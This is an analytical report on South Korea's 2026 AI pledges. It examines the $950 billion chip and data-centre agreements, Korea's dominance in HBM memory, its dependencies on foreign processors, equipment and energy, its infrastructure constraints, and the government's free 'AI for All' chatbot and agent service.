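Both descriptions are partly right. A customer who orders memory is buying a product and does not own any part of the factory that makes it. But the initiative also included data centres and a stake in Naver, which are investments in the ordinary sense. Lee's wording could easily have led people to think that foreign companies were about to put $950 billion into South Korea, and Kim was right to correct this.

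Kim, however, made the orders sound firmer than the documents. How firm an order is depends on the kind of agreement:

- **An MOU or a letter of intent** normally lets the buyer walk away without paying for any chips, although the two sides may have to keep information secret or negotiate for a while.
- **A long-term purchase agreement** is a contract. The buyer commits to a certain quantity over several years, at a fixed price or one that follows an agreed rule. Some contracts require a deposit, or payment even for chips the buyer no longer wants. A buyer who breaks the contract may owe damages.

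Kim was describing the second kind, and he called the agreements "advance contracts". But Samsung and Broadcom had signed an MOU, and SK and Nvidia had signed letters of intent. So in July, the $950 billion was an estimate of what customers would buy if everything went to plan.

Amodei said at the summit that Anthropic had already signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Cherney and Yang. He gave no quantities or prices, and it is unclear whether Kim included these deals in his total.

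### Is $950 billion a plausible amount?

Spread evenly over five years, $950 billion is $190 billion a year: $150 billion for SK and $40 billion for Samsung.

SK's part is large but believable at current prices. SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would bring in about $315 billion, and $150 billion would be just under half of that. The true share is probably lower, since some of SK's $750 billion seems to be for data centres.

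Even the full $190 billion a year is only about 60 percent of what SK Hynix alone now sells, and the agreements would make up a smaller share of SK Hynix's and Samsung's combined sales. For Samsung, $40 billion a year would equal about a third of its planned yearly investment in South Korea.

The same sum would have looked implausibly large a year earlier. Nam reported that SK Hynix's revenue had risen 328 percent in a year, which means it was about 24 trillion won a quarter in 2025. At that rate, SK's part of the deals would have been worth more than twice the company's revenue.

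박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, attributed SK hynix's growth to higher memory prices and higher sales of its more expensive products. The $950 billion therefore depends on prices as well as quantities. If memory prices fell sharply, customers could buy every chip they had planned to and still pay far less than Kim announced.

### The data centres and Anthropic's request for permits

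Kim also announced plans for data centres with a combined capacity of about 5 GW and roughly 2 million graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used as AI processors. At SK Telecom's price, the plans would cost around 350 trillion won, or about $240 billion. They fit Lee's word "investment" better than the other announcements do, although Korean companies might end up paying for much of the work.

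The 5 GW probably doesn't add to the June plan. Kim said the visit had turned the megaprojects into concrete arrangements with foreign companies, and SK and Naver, which would build the data centres, were already responsible for much of the 8.4 GW in the first phase. The summit added the names of likely customers and suppliers. The customers are important because SK Telecom hopes to pay for construction partly through long-term contracts with the companies that will use the computers.

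Anthropic accounts for 1 GW. It signed its MOU with SK Telecom and intends to join data-centre projects that SK Telecom is already pursuing. Kim said Amodei had been open to increasing that, perhaps to 2 or 3 GW, and had called South Korea currently the best place to build an AI data centre quickly.

But Amodei attached a condition, telling Lee in their meeting that "regulatory approvals are key" and asking for help getting them soon. Lee replied, "Speed is one thing I'm known for." The account comes only from the Korean side, through Kim's remarks to reporters, but the request is easy to believe. A data centre earns nothing while a permit or grid connection is pending, and a long delay may leave its processors out of date.

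In June, the government had promised faster permits. Bae reported that developing an industrial complex took over ten years and that a new system would cut that time by more than half. Even four or five years would be a long time for an AI company, so sites that already have land and power are much more attractive.

SK Telecom and Nvidia plan up to 2 GW of data-centre capacity. NVIDIA (2026) had announced a "gigawatt-scale" version before the summit, on 7 June, three weeks before the megaprojects. This timing is relevant to the opposition's later charge that Lee took credit for deals between companies. Reuters reported that the 2 GW data centre would come online in 2027, but Nvidia promised only the *first* site by then. SK Telecom would add the rest in stages.

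### Naver's $10 billion and Hyundai's robots

The Naver deal was the one with the most detailed published terms, and they show how much can stand between an announcement and a payment. Kim presented it as a $10 billion plan, with $1 billion from Nvidia and up to $9 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. NVIDIA (2026) described the terms more carefully:

1. Brookfield had signed a "nonbinding term sheet", a list of proposed terms that it could still abandon.
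2. Nvidia would buy its stake in Naver only once Naver had at least $9 billion of committed financing from other sources.
3. Naver would pay whatever else the project needed.

If Brookfield withdrew, Naver would have to find the $9 billion elsewhere or lose Nvidia's money too. Nvidia would get some of its money back in any case, because Naver would buy Nvidia's processors to fill the data centre.

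The planned data centre is smaller than some reports suggested. Yi wrote that Naver would use the $10 billion to build AI factories (Nvidia's term for large AI data centres) worldwide at gigawatt scale. Nvidia described an expansion of Naver's existing site in the Korean city of Sejong, from the 55 megawatts announced in June to 200 megawatts by 2028. In a blog post on the summit, Nvidia put this at roughly 100,000 GPUs.

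Ten billion dollars for 200 megawatts works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is very close to SK Telecom's estimate. Naver wants to reach 1 gigawatt eventually, and at that price it would need another $40 billion.

Hyundai's agreements were about products and research more than money. Hyundai and Nvidia will create a "robot reference platform", a standard design that universities and startups can use to build and test their own robots. Hyundai will also use Nvidia's system for self-driving cars. It also plans an "autonomous vehicle foundry" with the American robotaxi company Waymo. The name, borrowed from chipmaking, suggests that Hyundai would manufacture self-driving vehicles for other companies. Samsung SDS, Samsung's information technology company, agreed with Anthropic to develop new markets and train AI engineers.

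### What had followed by December 2026?

By the end of the year, the memory plans had moved furthest, while the large data centres were mostly still in preparation.

| Plan | Firmest known step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix's memory sales | Long-term contracts with 14 customers | Reported in October 2026 |
| Samsung and Broadcom, $200 billion | MOU, with talks on contracts | July 2026 |
| Ulsan data centre, first 100 megawatts | Under construction; opening planned for the second half of 2027 | September 2026 |
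| Ulsan expansion to about 900 megawatts | Talks with technology companies | September 2026 |
| SK Telecom's 15 GW plan | New subsidiary with 750 billion won; agreement on power equipment | By November 2026 |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia, up to 2 GW | Letter of intent | July 2026 |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic, 1 GW | MOU | July 2026 |
| Naver, $10 billion | Non-binding term sheet and a conditional investment | July 2026 |

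SK Hynix's supply contracts are the best evidence that demand was real. 박 reported on 28 October that the company had signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. They cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years, and some customers wanted longer ones. Prices can follow the market within an agreed range.

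SK Hynix did not publish the value of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $750 billion they cover. The contracts fit the July announcement quite well, since SK's part of the announced deals would also take up about half of the company's current sales. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, and customers signing five-year contracts evidently take that possibility seriously.

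The company was also bringing a new plant in Cheongju up to full capacity by the end of the year, and it expected its first plant in Yongin to start operating in 2027. Both plants belong to the half of the June plan that uses existing or previously planned sites.

Ulsan was the most advanced of SK's data-centre projects. Lee (2026) reported in September, in the Korea Times article *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*, that SK and AWS were building the first 100 megawatts. SK put the investment at about 7 trillion won. Chey said talks on the expansion had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that he hoped to announce it soon. The 100 megawatts under construction were only about one percent of the 8.4 GW planned for the first phase nationwide.

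SK Telecom also set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to find sites, build substations and attract customers for the rest of its plan, and its board approved 750 billion won for the subsidiary through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. This is less than a thousandth of what 15 GW would cost. It may be enough to prepare the sites, but customers, partners and lenders would have to provide nearly all the money for the data centres themselves.

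In November SK Telecom signed a partnership with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean maker of power equipment. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres* reported that the companies wanted to secure equipment for the high-voltage substations that large data centres need. This was a practical step, but a construction permit or a signed customer for one of the new gigawatt-scale sites would be much stronger evidence that SK Telecom will build them.

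Chey defended the megaprojects at the summit as a realistic response to demand. Seven weeks later, at the forum in Ulsan, he sounded less sure and said he worried about making "huge investments" without much return. He said AI companies would eventually have to pay for further growth from their own earnings.

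## Is South Korea irreplaceable in the AI supply chain?

South Korea is irreplaceable in memory chips for now. Its companies earn about four-fifths of the world's HBM revenue and two-thirds of the revenue from DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. No other country has enough factories to take over. But other countries could build more within ten years, so Lee's claim is much less certain over that period.

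Memory is also only one part of the supply chain. South Korea buys its AI processors, its most advanced chipmaking machines and most of its energy from abroad.

Nine days before the speech, SK chairman Chey Tae-won had sounded less confident than Lee. "We haven't found anything that only Korea can make," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *Choi Tae-won* (an alternative spelling of his name). He was talking about Korean manufacturing as a whole and was far more optimistic about memory chips.

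### How HBM works and how companies make it

HBM exists because ordinary memory is too slow to keep an AI processor busy. One stack of HBM4 can deliver about 2 terabytes of data a second, while an ordinary memory module in a server delivers about 50 gigabytes.

Suppose a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the processor must read all of them for each new word. Eight stacks of HBM4 could supply them about 160 times a second, compared with about four times for eight ordinary memory modules.

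Most of the difference comes from the number of data lines, which is 2,048 in an HBM4 stack and 64 in an ordinary module. Running 2,048 lines is practical only over very short distances, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor.

To make HBM, a company produces DRAM chips with thousands of tiny copper-filled holes through them. It grinds the chips very thin and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base chip, which handles data traffic to the processor. Another company, often the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, then mounts the finished stacks and the processor in one package.

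Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer turns out well 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks will work. If that rate drops to 97 percent, only about 69 percent of stacks will work. A newcomer with a slightly worse process would throw away far more of its output.

### Why a new supplier takes years

A memory maker cannot sell HBM for a processor until the customer has qualified it. The customer tests samples with its processor to see whether they run fast enough, stay cool enough and keep working without errors. The tests are strict because a faulty stack is hard to replace later, and the processor beside it may cost tens of thousands of dollars.

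In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce found that even SK Hynix, the market leader, was having trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customers' approval. Full production slipped to the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

A company new to memory would first need a factory and a competitive DRAM manufacturing process. It would then have to learn to stack the chips and pass customers' tests, while the established companies developed newer products. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in quantity in February and was already sending customers samples of the next generation in May.

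Factories are also slow to build. In April 2024, SK Hynix announced a plant in Indiana that will package HBM but not make the DRAM inside it. The company was still building the plant in July 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027*.

SK Hynix told investors that its strengths, including its production yield and its customers' trust, "cannot be replicated in a short period of time". *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) quotes this remark while describing how quickly Samsung was catching up. A newcomer may need many years, but a company that already makes HBM can narrow the gap considerably in a few months.

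### How large is the Korean share?

The best public series is Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which estimates each company's share of revenue. The Korean totals in the table are the sums of the Korean companies' shares.

| Quarter | SK Hynix, HBM | Samsung, HBM | Micron, HBM | Korean total, HBM | Korean total, all DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 79% | 72% |
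| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 79% | 66% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 79% | 68% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 79% | 67% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 83% | 63% |

SK Hynix lost 14 percentage points of the HBM market in a year, but Samsung gained more, so South Korea's share rose. This increase matters for Lee's claim, which is about the country rather than either company.

The split between the two companies is uncertain. Kwon reported that the investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in this boom. Bernstein's growth rates also imply that the two were nearly level in the second quarter, although Counterpoint put SK Hynix far ahead in that quarter. Bernstein estimated revenue indirectly, from export statistics for the regions where each company produces HBM.

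The Korea Times' *Korea's ambitious AI vision* put the Korean share at 80 percent, which is Counterpoint's number rounded. Chanlett-Avery and Lee wrote that the two companies control "roughly 90%" of global HBM supply, but gave no source.

The higher figure is probably out of date. Around 2022, industry estimates put the Korean companies' share at about 90 percent and that of Micron, their American rival, at about 10 percent. Micron's share has since roughly doubled. The 90 percent could also refer to the amount of memory rather than revenue, but this seems less likely because, according to Kwon, the bank UBS forecast 2027 shares by amount of memory at 41 percent for Samsung and 39 percent for SK Hynix, which also add up to 80.

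Samsung and SK Hynix earn far more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM. Together they sold about $128 billion of DRAM, including HBM, in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (Park, 2026). If Bernstein is right, about an eighth of that was HBM. AI data centres also need large amounts of ordinary server memory, and the two companies had 66.5 percent of the whole DRAM market.

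### What would it take to replace Korean output?

Suppose all Korean production of HBM stopped, perhaps because of a war. If South Korea makes 80 percent of the world's HBM, other producers make 20 percent and would have to make five times as much to keep the world's supply unchanged. If South Korea makes 90 percent, they would have to make ten times as much. In general, they would have to multiply their output by 1 ÷ (1 − the Korean share).

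Growing demand also makes the task harder. The last column of this table uses 60 percent growth, the low end of what Chey said customers wanted for 2027.

| Korean share | Growth needed to meet today's demand | Growth needed if demand rises 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent (all DRAM) | 3 times | 5 times |
| 80 percent (HBM) | 5 times | 8 times |
| 90 percent (HBM, higher figure) | 10 times | 16 times |

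Ten percentage points of market share double the size of the task here, because they halve the output that the rest of the world starts with.

Micron could try to save time by switching its ordinary DRAM factories to HBM, but it probably doesn't have enough of them. By Bernstein's and TrendForce's estimates, Korean HBM sales in the third quarter equalled about 41 percent of Micron's total DRAM sales. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found that HBM was selling at close to the price of ordinary DRAM, so Korean HBM should also equal roughly 41 percent of Micron's DRAM when measured in bits. HBM takes about three times as much silicon for the same amount of memory. Micron would therefore need around 120 percent of its present DRAM capacity to replace the Korean HBM.

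Even a much smaller disruption would be hard to offset. If South Korea lost an eighth of its HBM output, the world would lose 10 percent of its supply, and producers elsewhere would have to raise their output by half to replace it.

### Is demand really outrunning supply?

Chey made the strongest case for South Korea's importance at a press briefing on 15 July. He said that customers wanted 60 to 100 percent more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, and that hardly any new production capacity would open that year. He described "near-chaotic lobbying" by companies and expected governments to start pressuring one another over memory soon.

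Chey's forecast for total chip demand was probably a little high. He expected it to grow by at least 50 to 60 percent because AI already accounted for more than half of demand. That is right if AI demand doubles, but if AI demand grows by 60 percent, total demand grows by only a little over 30 percent, unless other buyers also want more.

He also exaggerated the lack of new supply. SK Hynix planned to open the first clean room of its new Yongin plant in February 2027, although it would take time to install the machines and reach full output.

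The shortage is still real. Park reported that large American cloud companies ordered extra server memory even after they had finished negotiating multiyear supply contracts. SK Hynix kept about 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. So customers were paying about five times what it cost the company to make and sell its chips, and they probably wouldn't do that if they could buy the same thing elsewhere.

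Chey called these prices "abnormal" and said they had to come down. High prices make computers and phones more expensive, which shrinks the market, and they encourage new competitors. He cited Elon Musk's interest in making chips as an early sign of new competition. A company chairman rarely asks for lower prices on his own product, so he probably meant the warning seriously.

### What could weaken the position over ten years?

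**Micron** is the rival best placed to grow, since it already makes HBM that customers have approved. So far it has not gained on the Korean companies, and its HBM share fell to 18 percent after four quarters at 21 percent. But AI companies have good reason to want a supplier outside South Korea. In May, Anthropic named Micron as a partner alongside Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Cherney and Yang.

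**CXMT**, China's largest DRAM maker, is growing faster from a lower base. Counterpoint estimates that its share of the DRAM market rose from 4 percent to 10 percent in a year, and it raised more money by listing its shares in late July. It does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures. But Yoo (2026) reported in August, in *China's chipmaking push 'truly chilling,' South Korean minister says*, that South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, found China's progress on the technology and equipment for high-end AI memory "truly chilling".

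CXMT could hurt the Korean companies before it sells any HBM abroad. If it drove down the price of ordinary DRAM, Samsung and SK Hynix would lose much of the profit that pays for their new factories.

**The memory price cycle** is an older danger. Memory makers tend to build factories when prices are high, and prices fall when those factories open together. Eskesen, an economist at the brokerage CLSA, told The Korea Times in June that a downturn would spread to the rest of the economy through exports and investment.

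Long-term contracts should soften the next downturn, but they don't necessarily protect sellers when prices fall, since SK Hynix's contracts let prices follow the market within an agreed range. Park reported that long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, which limits how far prices rise in a boom.

A downturn would make South Korea poorer but might not make it easier to replace. Earlier downturns bankrupted weaker rivals, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and left the surviving companies with more of the market.

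Designing around HBM would only partly reduce customers' dependence on South Korea. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq have designed processors that keep data in memory on the processor itself. This memory is very fast but holds much less than HBM, so a large model needs many processors or very large ones. Other designs use ordinary DRAM, but South Korea has two-thirds of the sales in that market.

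American pressure may be the hardest of these problems for Lee to deal with. Chey warned in July that high prices could bring the kind of retaliation other Asian exporters had faced and, according to the Korea Times editorial, drew a comparison to Japan in the 1980s.

Japan dominated the DRAM market in the early 1980s. American chipmakers asked their government for protection, and in 1986 the two countries signed an agreement on semiconductors. The United States kept up the pressure until foreign chips had about 20 percent of the Japanese market in the early 1990s. Japan's industry came to specialise in materials and equipment, while South Korea and Taiwan moved into chip production, according to Asia Business Daily's *Challenges and Responses in the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*. South Korea therefore owes some of its present position to Japan's loss of the same position.

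The comparison has limits. Several American companies competed with Japan in memory in the 1980s, but Micron is now the only large American memory maker. The biggest American technology companies need Korean chips, and a tariff would make their data centres more expensive.

The United States has pressed South Korea anyway, threatening 100 percent tariffs on chips in January 2026. Asia News Network's *When the chips are down* reported that Taiwan had just obtained an exemption arrangement, which suggested that Samsung and SK Hynix were the targets. Analysts saw the threat as a way to get chipmakers to move production to the United States.

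A dispute in November showed how American aims can conflict. SK Hynix was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and hoped to fund part of it by producing more storage chips at its plant in Dalian, China. That required sending American equipment to Dalian, which the US Commerce Department was reluctant to allow. James Jungbok Lee's Asia Times commentary *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026) argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants.

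If SK Hynix builds memory plants abroad, it may remain irreplaceable even as South Korea becomes easier to replace. Chey said in July that SK was looking for sites all over the world, including in the United States, and would choose based on speed and scale. *Chey Tae-won* (Seo, 2026) reports that by September he was also considering a plant in Japan, possibly shared with the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. Building abroad would make sense for SK and its customers, but it would work against Lee's pledge.

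In ten years South Korea will probably still be the largest producer of advanced memory. Whether the world could manage without its production will depend mostly on how much capacity Micron and the Korean companies build outside the country, and on whether CXMT learns to make competitive HBM.

### What does South Korea need from others?

South Korea relies on foreign companies at nearly every other stage of the chain. Nvidia was named as the supplier of AI processors for the data centres announced in San Francisco. Korean startups also design AI processors, but *South Korea AI Semiconductor*, from the US International Trade Administration, lists AI chips among the country's weaker areas, along with advanced packaging, materials and equipment.

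Samsung's foundry business can make advanced processors, but TSMC is well ahead. AMRO, an organisation that monitors Asian economies, considers South Korea comparatively weak in chip design and processors, and expects these areas to matter more as the industry develops. Even Korean HBM depends partly on Taiwan. TSMC makes the base chip for SK Hynix's HBM4, although Samsung makes its own.

Samsung and SK Hynix also need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines for the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light. It therefore has a stronger claim to be irreplaceable than either Korean memory maker.

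South Korea also imports nearly all its oil and gas. Chanlett-Avery and Lee noted that the war with Iran had significantly disrupted South Korea's energy markets in 2026. Higher fuel prices make electricity more expensive for chip plants and data centres.

The most capable AI models come from American companies, and access to them can stop suddenly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, cited a temporary suspension that cut allied countries off from Anthropic's best models. In CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, Navin Girishankar argues that South Korea should help write the rules for access so that it doesn't depend on individual companies' decisions.

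According to Kim Yong-bum, Lee's policy chief, Huang and other American executives in San Francisco said South Korea could also build its own model, though it would be difficult. They said that with investment the country could have a top model soon, and that it should have one even though it could use other countries' models. The Korea Herald reported these remarks in its account of the dinner after the summit.

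The American guests named in that account had a commercial interest in the advice. They were Huang and Tan, whose companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, sell the chips that such a project would need, and Rani Borkar, an executive at Microsoft, which rents out computing power. Kim was also passing on praise for his own government's ambitions. The executives may still be right that South Korea has the engineers and the money, but they gave no cost or date, and a model that is among the best this year can fall behind within months.

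In an earlier study, from February, CSIS was more doubtful about independence in AI. It concluded that South Korea would struggle to achieve it alone because AI's many layers depend on one another, according to Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy*.

These dependencies limit the leverage South Korea gets from its memory chips. If it withheld the chips to pressure the United States, it would risk losing processors, software and equipment that it can't make itself.

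### Does South Korea need to become an "ecosystem power"?

Girishankar thinks selling excellent products isn't enough. He wants South Korea to become an "ecosystem power", which he defines as a country whose companies control the points that others must build around, such as technical standards, interfaces and software platforms.

He compares the smartphone industry to Lego bricks. Thousands of companies make bricks, but a few decide how the bricks connect, and everyone else has to follow them. Samsung makes phones, screens, processors and memory, yet its phones run on Google's Android and its processors use designs from the British company Arm. Because other companies control how these parts work together, Samsung could be replaced more easily than its size suggests.

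Girishankar says a country needs five things to reach this position: new technology, large-scale production, influence over standards, capital and alliances. South Korea is already strong in the first two. He would use its large public investment funds to help with the rest, for example through investments abroad that tie Korean companies into other countries' industries.

His warning has some support in South Korea's trade with China. Its trade surplus with China, including Hong Kong, fell from $99.7 billion in 2018 to $19.6 billion in 2025 as customers switched from Korean suppliers to Chinese companies that could make the same electronics, batteries and other goods.

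HBM is his main example of a Korean product that has escaped this fate. He argues that Nvidia designs its processors around HBM, so replacing it would mean redesigning the chips, their packaging, the software and the data centres.

This shows that Nvidia needs HBM, but not that it needs *Korean* HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all build to a published industry standard. A customer changing suppliers has to spend time testing the new memory, but doesn't have to redesign the data centre. South Korea's advantage in HBM still rests mostly on production, which Girishankar considers a fragile kind of advantage.

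That could change as memory makers start offering base chips tailored to individual customers. A processor designed around one company's base chip would be harder to move to another supplier. South Korean industry leaders seem to agree with this general direction. In September they said the country had to develop new technologies and standards instead of quickly following others, according to *Korea's chip leaders urge push beyond fast-follower model* (Jie, 2026).

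Girishankar also recommends much closer ties with the United States and calls it a mistake to treat American and Chinese pressure as equivalent. This part of his argument is weaker. American pressure may have different motives, but a Korean company still has to plan for a tariff or a blocked shipment of equipment.

### Electricity, water and the 52-hour week

South Korea can remain irreplaceable only if its chipmakers can keep expanding at home, and several things stand in their way.

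South Korea appears to have plenty of electricity. Chey said in July that its power plants had a capacity of about 150 GW and that demand had never exceeded 100 GW, which leaves about 50 GW spare. The 18.4 GW of data centres planned for 2035 would use more than a third of this, not counting any new chip plants.

But much of the spare capacity isn't available all the time. Solar panels produce nothing at night, some plants are always closed for maintenance, and a safe grid needs a reserve for breakdowns. Chey said the country would need more plants that run around the clock, and he expected the government to start with nuclear power. A new reactor usually takes about a decade to plan and build, so it would come too late for the first data centres.

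Delivering the electricity may be the harder problem. Chey mentioned limits in substations and the grid. Power lines often take longer to build than the data centres they serve because they cross land belonging to many owners. This is a good argument for the government's plan to put most data centres outside the Seoul area, if the sites are near power plants.

Chip plants also use huge amounts of very pure water to wash silicon wafers. "Yongin still lacks water and power," Chey said of SK Hynix's largest new site, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won* (2026). He worried that rushing to meet SK's new, earlier completion date would cause serious accidents, and said some people at the company doubted it could manage so much at once.

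Chey said that national or local authorities had to provide the infrastructure for the planned plants in the southwest, and that SK would build there if they did it well.

The dispute over working hours is also about speed. South Korean law generally limits the working week to 52 hours, 40 regular and 12 overtime. Chipmakers want looser limits for engineers, who may need to work long hours when a new product runs into trouble. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan has called for much more flexible labour practices, and the Korea Times editorial supported exemptions for researchers in advanced technology.

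Chey argued that employers should respect the limit but that employees should be free to work more if they want to. However, an employee whose manager expects long hours may not feel free to refuse. Chey accepted that too many exceptions would make the rule useless and said any change needed broad public support.

The government was considering an exemption for companies that move to special zones in the provinces. This might help attract chip plants to the southwest, but it would do little for engineers who stay at the research centres near Seoul.

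The 52-hour workweek limit is probably a smaller obstacle than power or water. It has applied to large companies since 2018, and in that time SK Hynix built its lead in HBM and Samsung fell behind and then recovered. Longer hours might help engineers fix a faulty design a few weeks sooner, but they wouldn't make up for a lack of electricity.

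## What do the pledges to use AI at home and spread it abroad involve?

Lee's second and third pledges depend on people using AI, in South Korea and abroad respectively, whereas his first depends on what South Korean factories can make. The second has firmer plans, including a free AI service for the whole population, due to open on 15 December 2026. The third relies largely on a planned campus for international organisations, the Global AI Hub, which still had no site in late November.

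### How would the test bed work?

Lee's feedback loop between data and better AI might work like this in a car plant that installs cameras and an AI model to check its welds:

1. The model flags welds that look weak, and inspectors record which warnings were right.
2. The developer uses these records to retrain the model.
3. The new version misses fewer bad welds and raises fewer false alarms, so the plant puts it on more production lines.
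4. More lines produce more records, including examples of rare faults, and the developer can sell the better model to other plants.

Such data is valuable because it is scarce. Developers could train chatbots on text from the internet, but there is no comparable public archive of welds, robot movements or warehouse accidents. Collecting this data requires running the machines that produce it, and South Korea has many of them.

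The steelmaker POSCO has shown that part of the loop can work. At its plant in Pohang, cameras and sensors track the raw materials and temperature of a blast furnace, and an AI model predicts how the furnace will behave and adjusts it. POSCO reported that the system increased output by about 240 tonnes of molten iron a day. In 2019 the World Economic Forum added the company to its list of model factories.

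But POSCO owned the furnace, the data and the extra iron. Lee was inviting outside developers, some of them foreign, into other people's factories.

A manufacturer has good reasons to hesitate to share its data, which may reveal how it makes its products and how often they fail. A developer that learns from one battery maker could also sell the improved system to a competitor. The manufacturer might ask for a discount or a share of later sales. It might also forbid the developer to use the data anywhere else, which would stop the loop at the fourth step.

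Under a 2022 South Korean law on the digital transformation of industry, a company that invests in producing industrial data has the right to use and profit from it. If it gives the data to another company, both may use it unless they agree otherwise. The law therefore leaves most of the important terms to private contracts. The government also restricts exports of technology it considers vital to the country, so a foreign developer might not be able to take data from a chip or battery plant out of the country.

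The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 includes a general-purpose model for machines and a system for collecting and using high-quality data for physical AI, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Shared data would probably help startups most, since a company like Hyundai can collect data in its own factories.

The loop also needs buyers for Korean AI. In December, industry figures and academics argued that the AI budget would help Korean companies grow only if the government led in creating early demand, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The budget gives them some reason to worry. Korea has promised to be the best at using AI, but the science ministry proposed only 1.9 trillion won for AI services and their use, compared with about 5.6 trillion for building top-level AI models and technology.

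Other ministries will also fund the use of AI. The interior ministry planned 1.47 trillion won for AI in government in 2027, 16 percent more than in 2026, according to *행안부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대* (강, 2026). Some of the money will go to moving public systems to the cloud and making them more reliable, rather than to AI. The spending also won't create many customers for factory robots, because private manufacturers would have to buy those.

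### What will people get from AI for All?

AI for All is the part of the second pledge that most South Koreans will notice. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs it, and everyone is to get free, unlimited use of a general chatbot similar to ChatGPT and an AI agent for public services. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and this one should tell people about benefits they could claim, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf.

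The companies may still charge for specialised or advanced features, or show advertisements with them, according to *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"* (안, 2026). "Free and unlimited" therefore covers only the basic functions.

On 28 August the government chose three groups of companies to run the service. Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, described their plans:

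| Leader of the group | How people will reach the service | What it will offer |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Through the messenger KakaoTalk, with no new app to install | Searches, reservations and payments in one conversation, using Kakao's Kanana and LG's EXAONE models |
| KT | Through a new service called Ieum | A general AI agent together with public services, education, finance and shopping, using several Korean models |
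| SK Telecom | By phone call and text message, among other ways | Identity checks, applications for public services and payments on the user's behalf |

SK Telecom's phone service is simple, but it may matter more for Lee's promise than it seems to, because people who find apps difficult could call for help with a benefit claim. People who already use ChatGPT will gain little from another chatbot.

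The plan became more ambitious over the summer. In mid-July the ministry intended to launch a chatbot with some public services in 2026 and give every citizen a personal agent from 2027. By September the companies were promising agents by the end of the year that could book and pay for things.

On 2 December the ministry said all three companies were going through a final review before the service opens on the 15th, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). If they keep to that date, Lee will have met the only dated commitment in his speech.

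Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet on 1 December that the service's technology would be almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A day later he said its quality would match that of global companies. Neither report mentions a test behind these claims. The first claim is more believable, but "90 percent as good" means little without a measure, because a model can handle most everyday questions well and still fail at a complicated form.

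The ministry prefers to judge the service by how many people use it. An official told companies in July that performance as users experience it mattered more than benchmark scores, and that the government might replace an operator with very few users after a yearly review. Counting users is a sensible way to find out whether people like a chatbot, but it won't show whether an agent gives wrong advice about a benefit. Haggard wrote in September that South Korea had not yet built the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

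### Is there enough money and computing power?

The government proposed 250 billion won (roughly $170 million) for AI for All in 2027. That is about 5,000 won per citizen, or 25,000 won (around $17) for each of the 10 million daily users the ministry says it could support. After the National Assembly's plenary session on 2 December, Kim still put the AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, the total the science ministry had proposed, so AI for All's share probably survived mostly intact.

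The 250 billion won includes rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors. An official told reporters that these would be enough, but whether they are depends heavily on how people use the service.

In July, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) gave a much more optimistic estimate, that 256 B200 processors could serve about 18.4 million people a day. One B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with a medium-sized model. The estimate assumes that each user asks four questions a day, each answer is 500 tokens long, and peak demand is six times the average.

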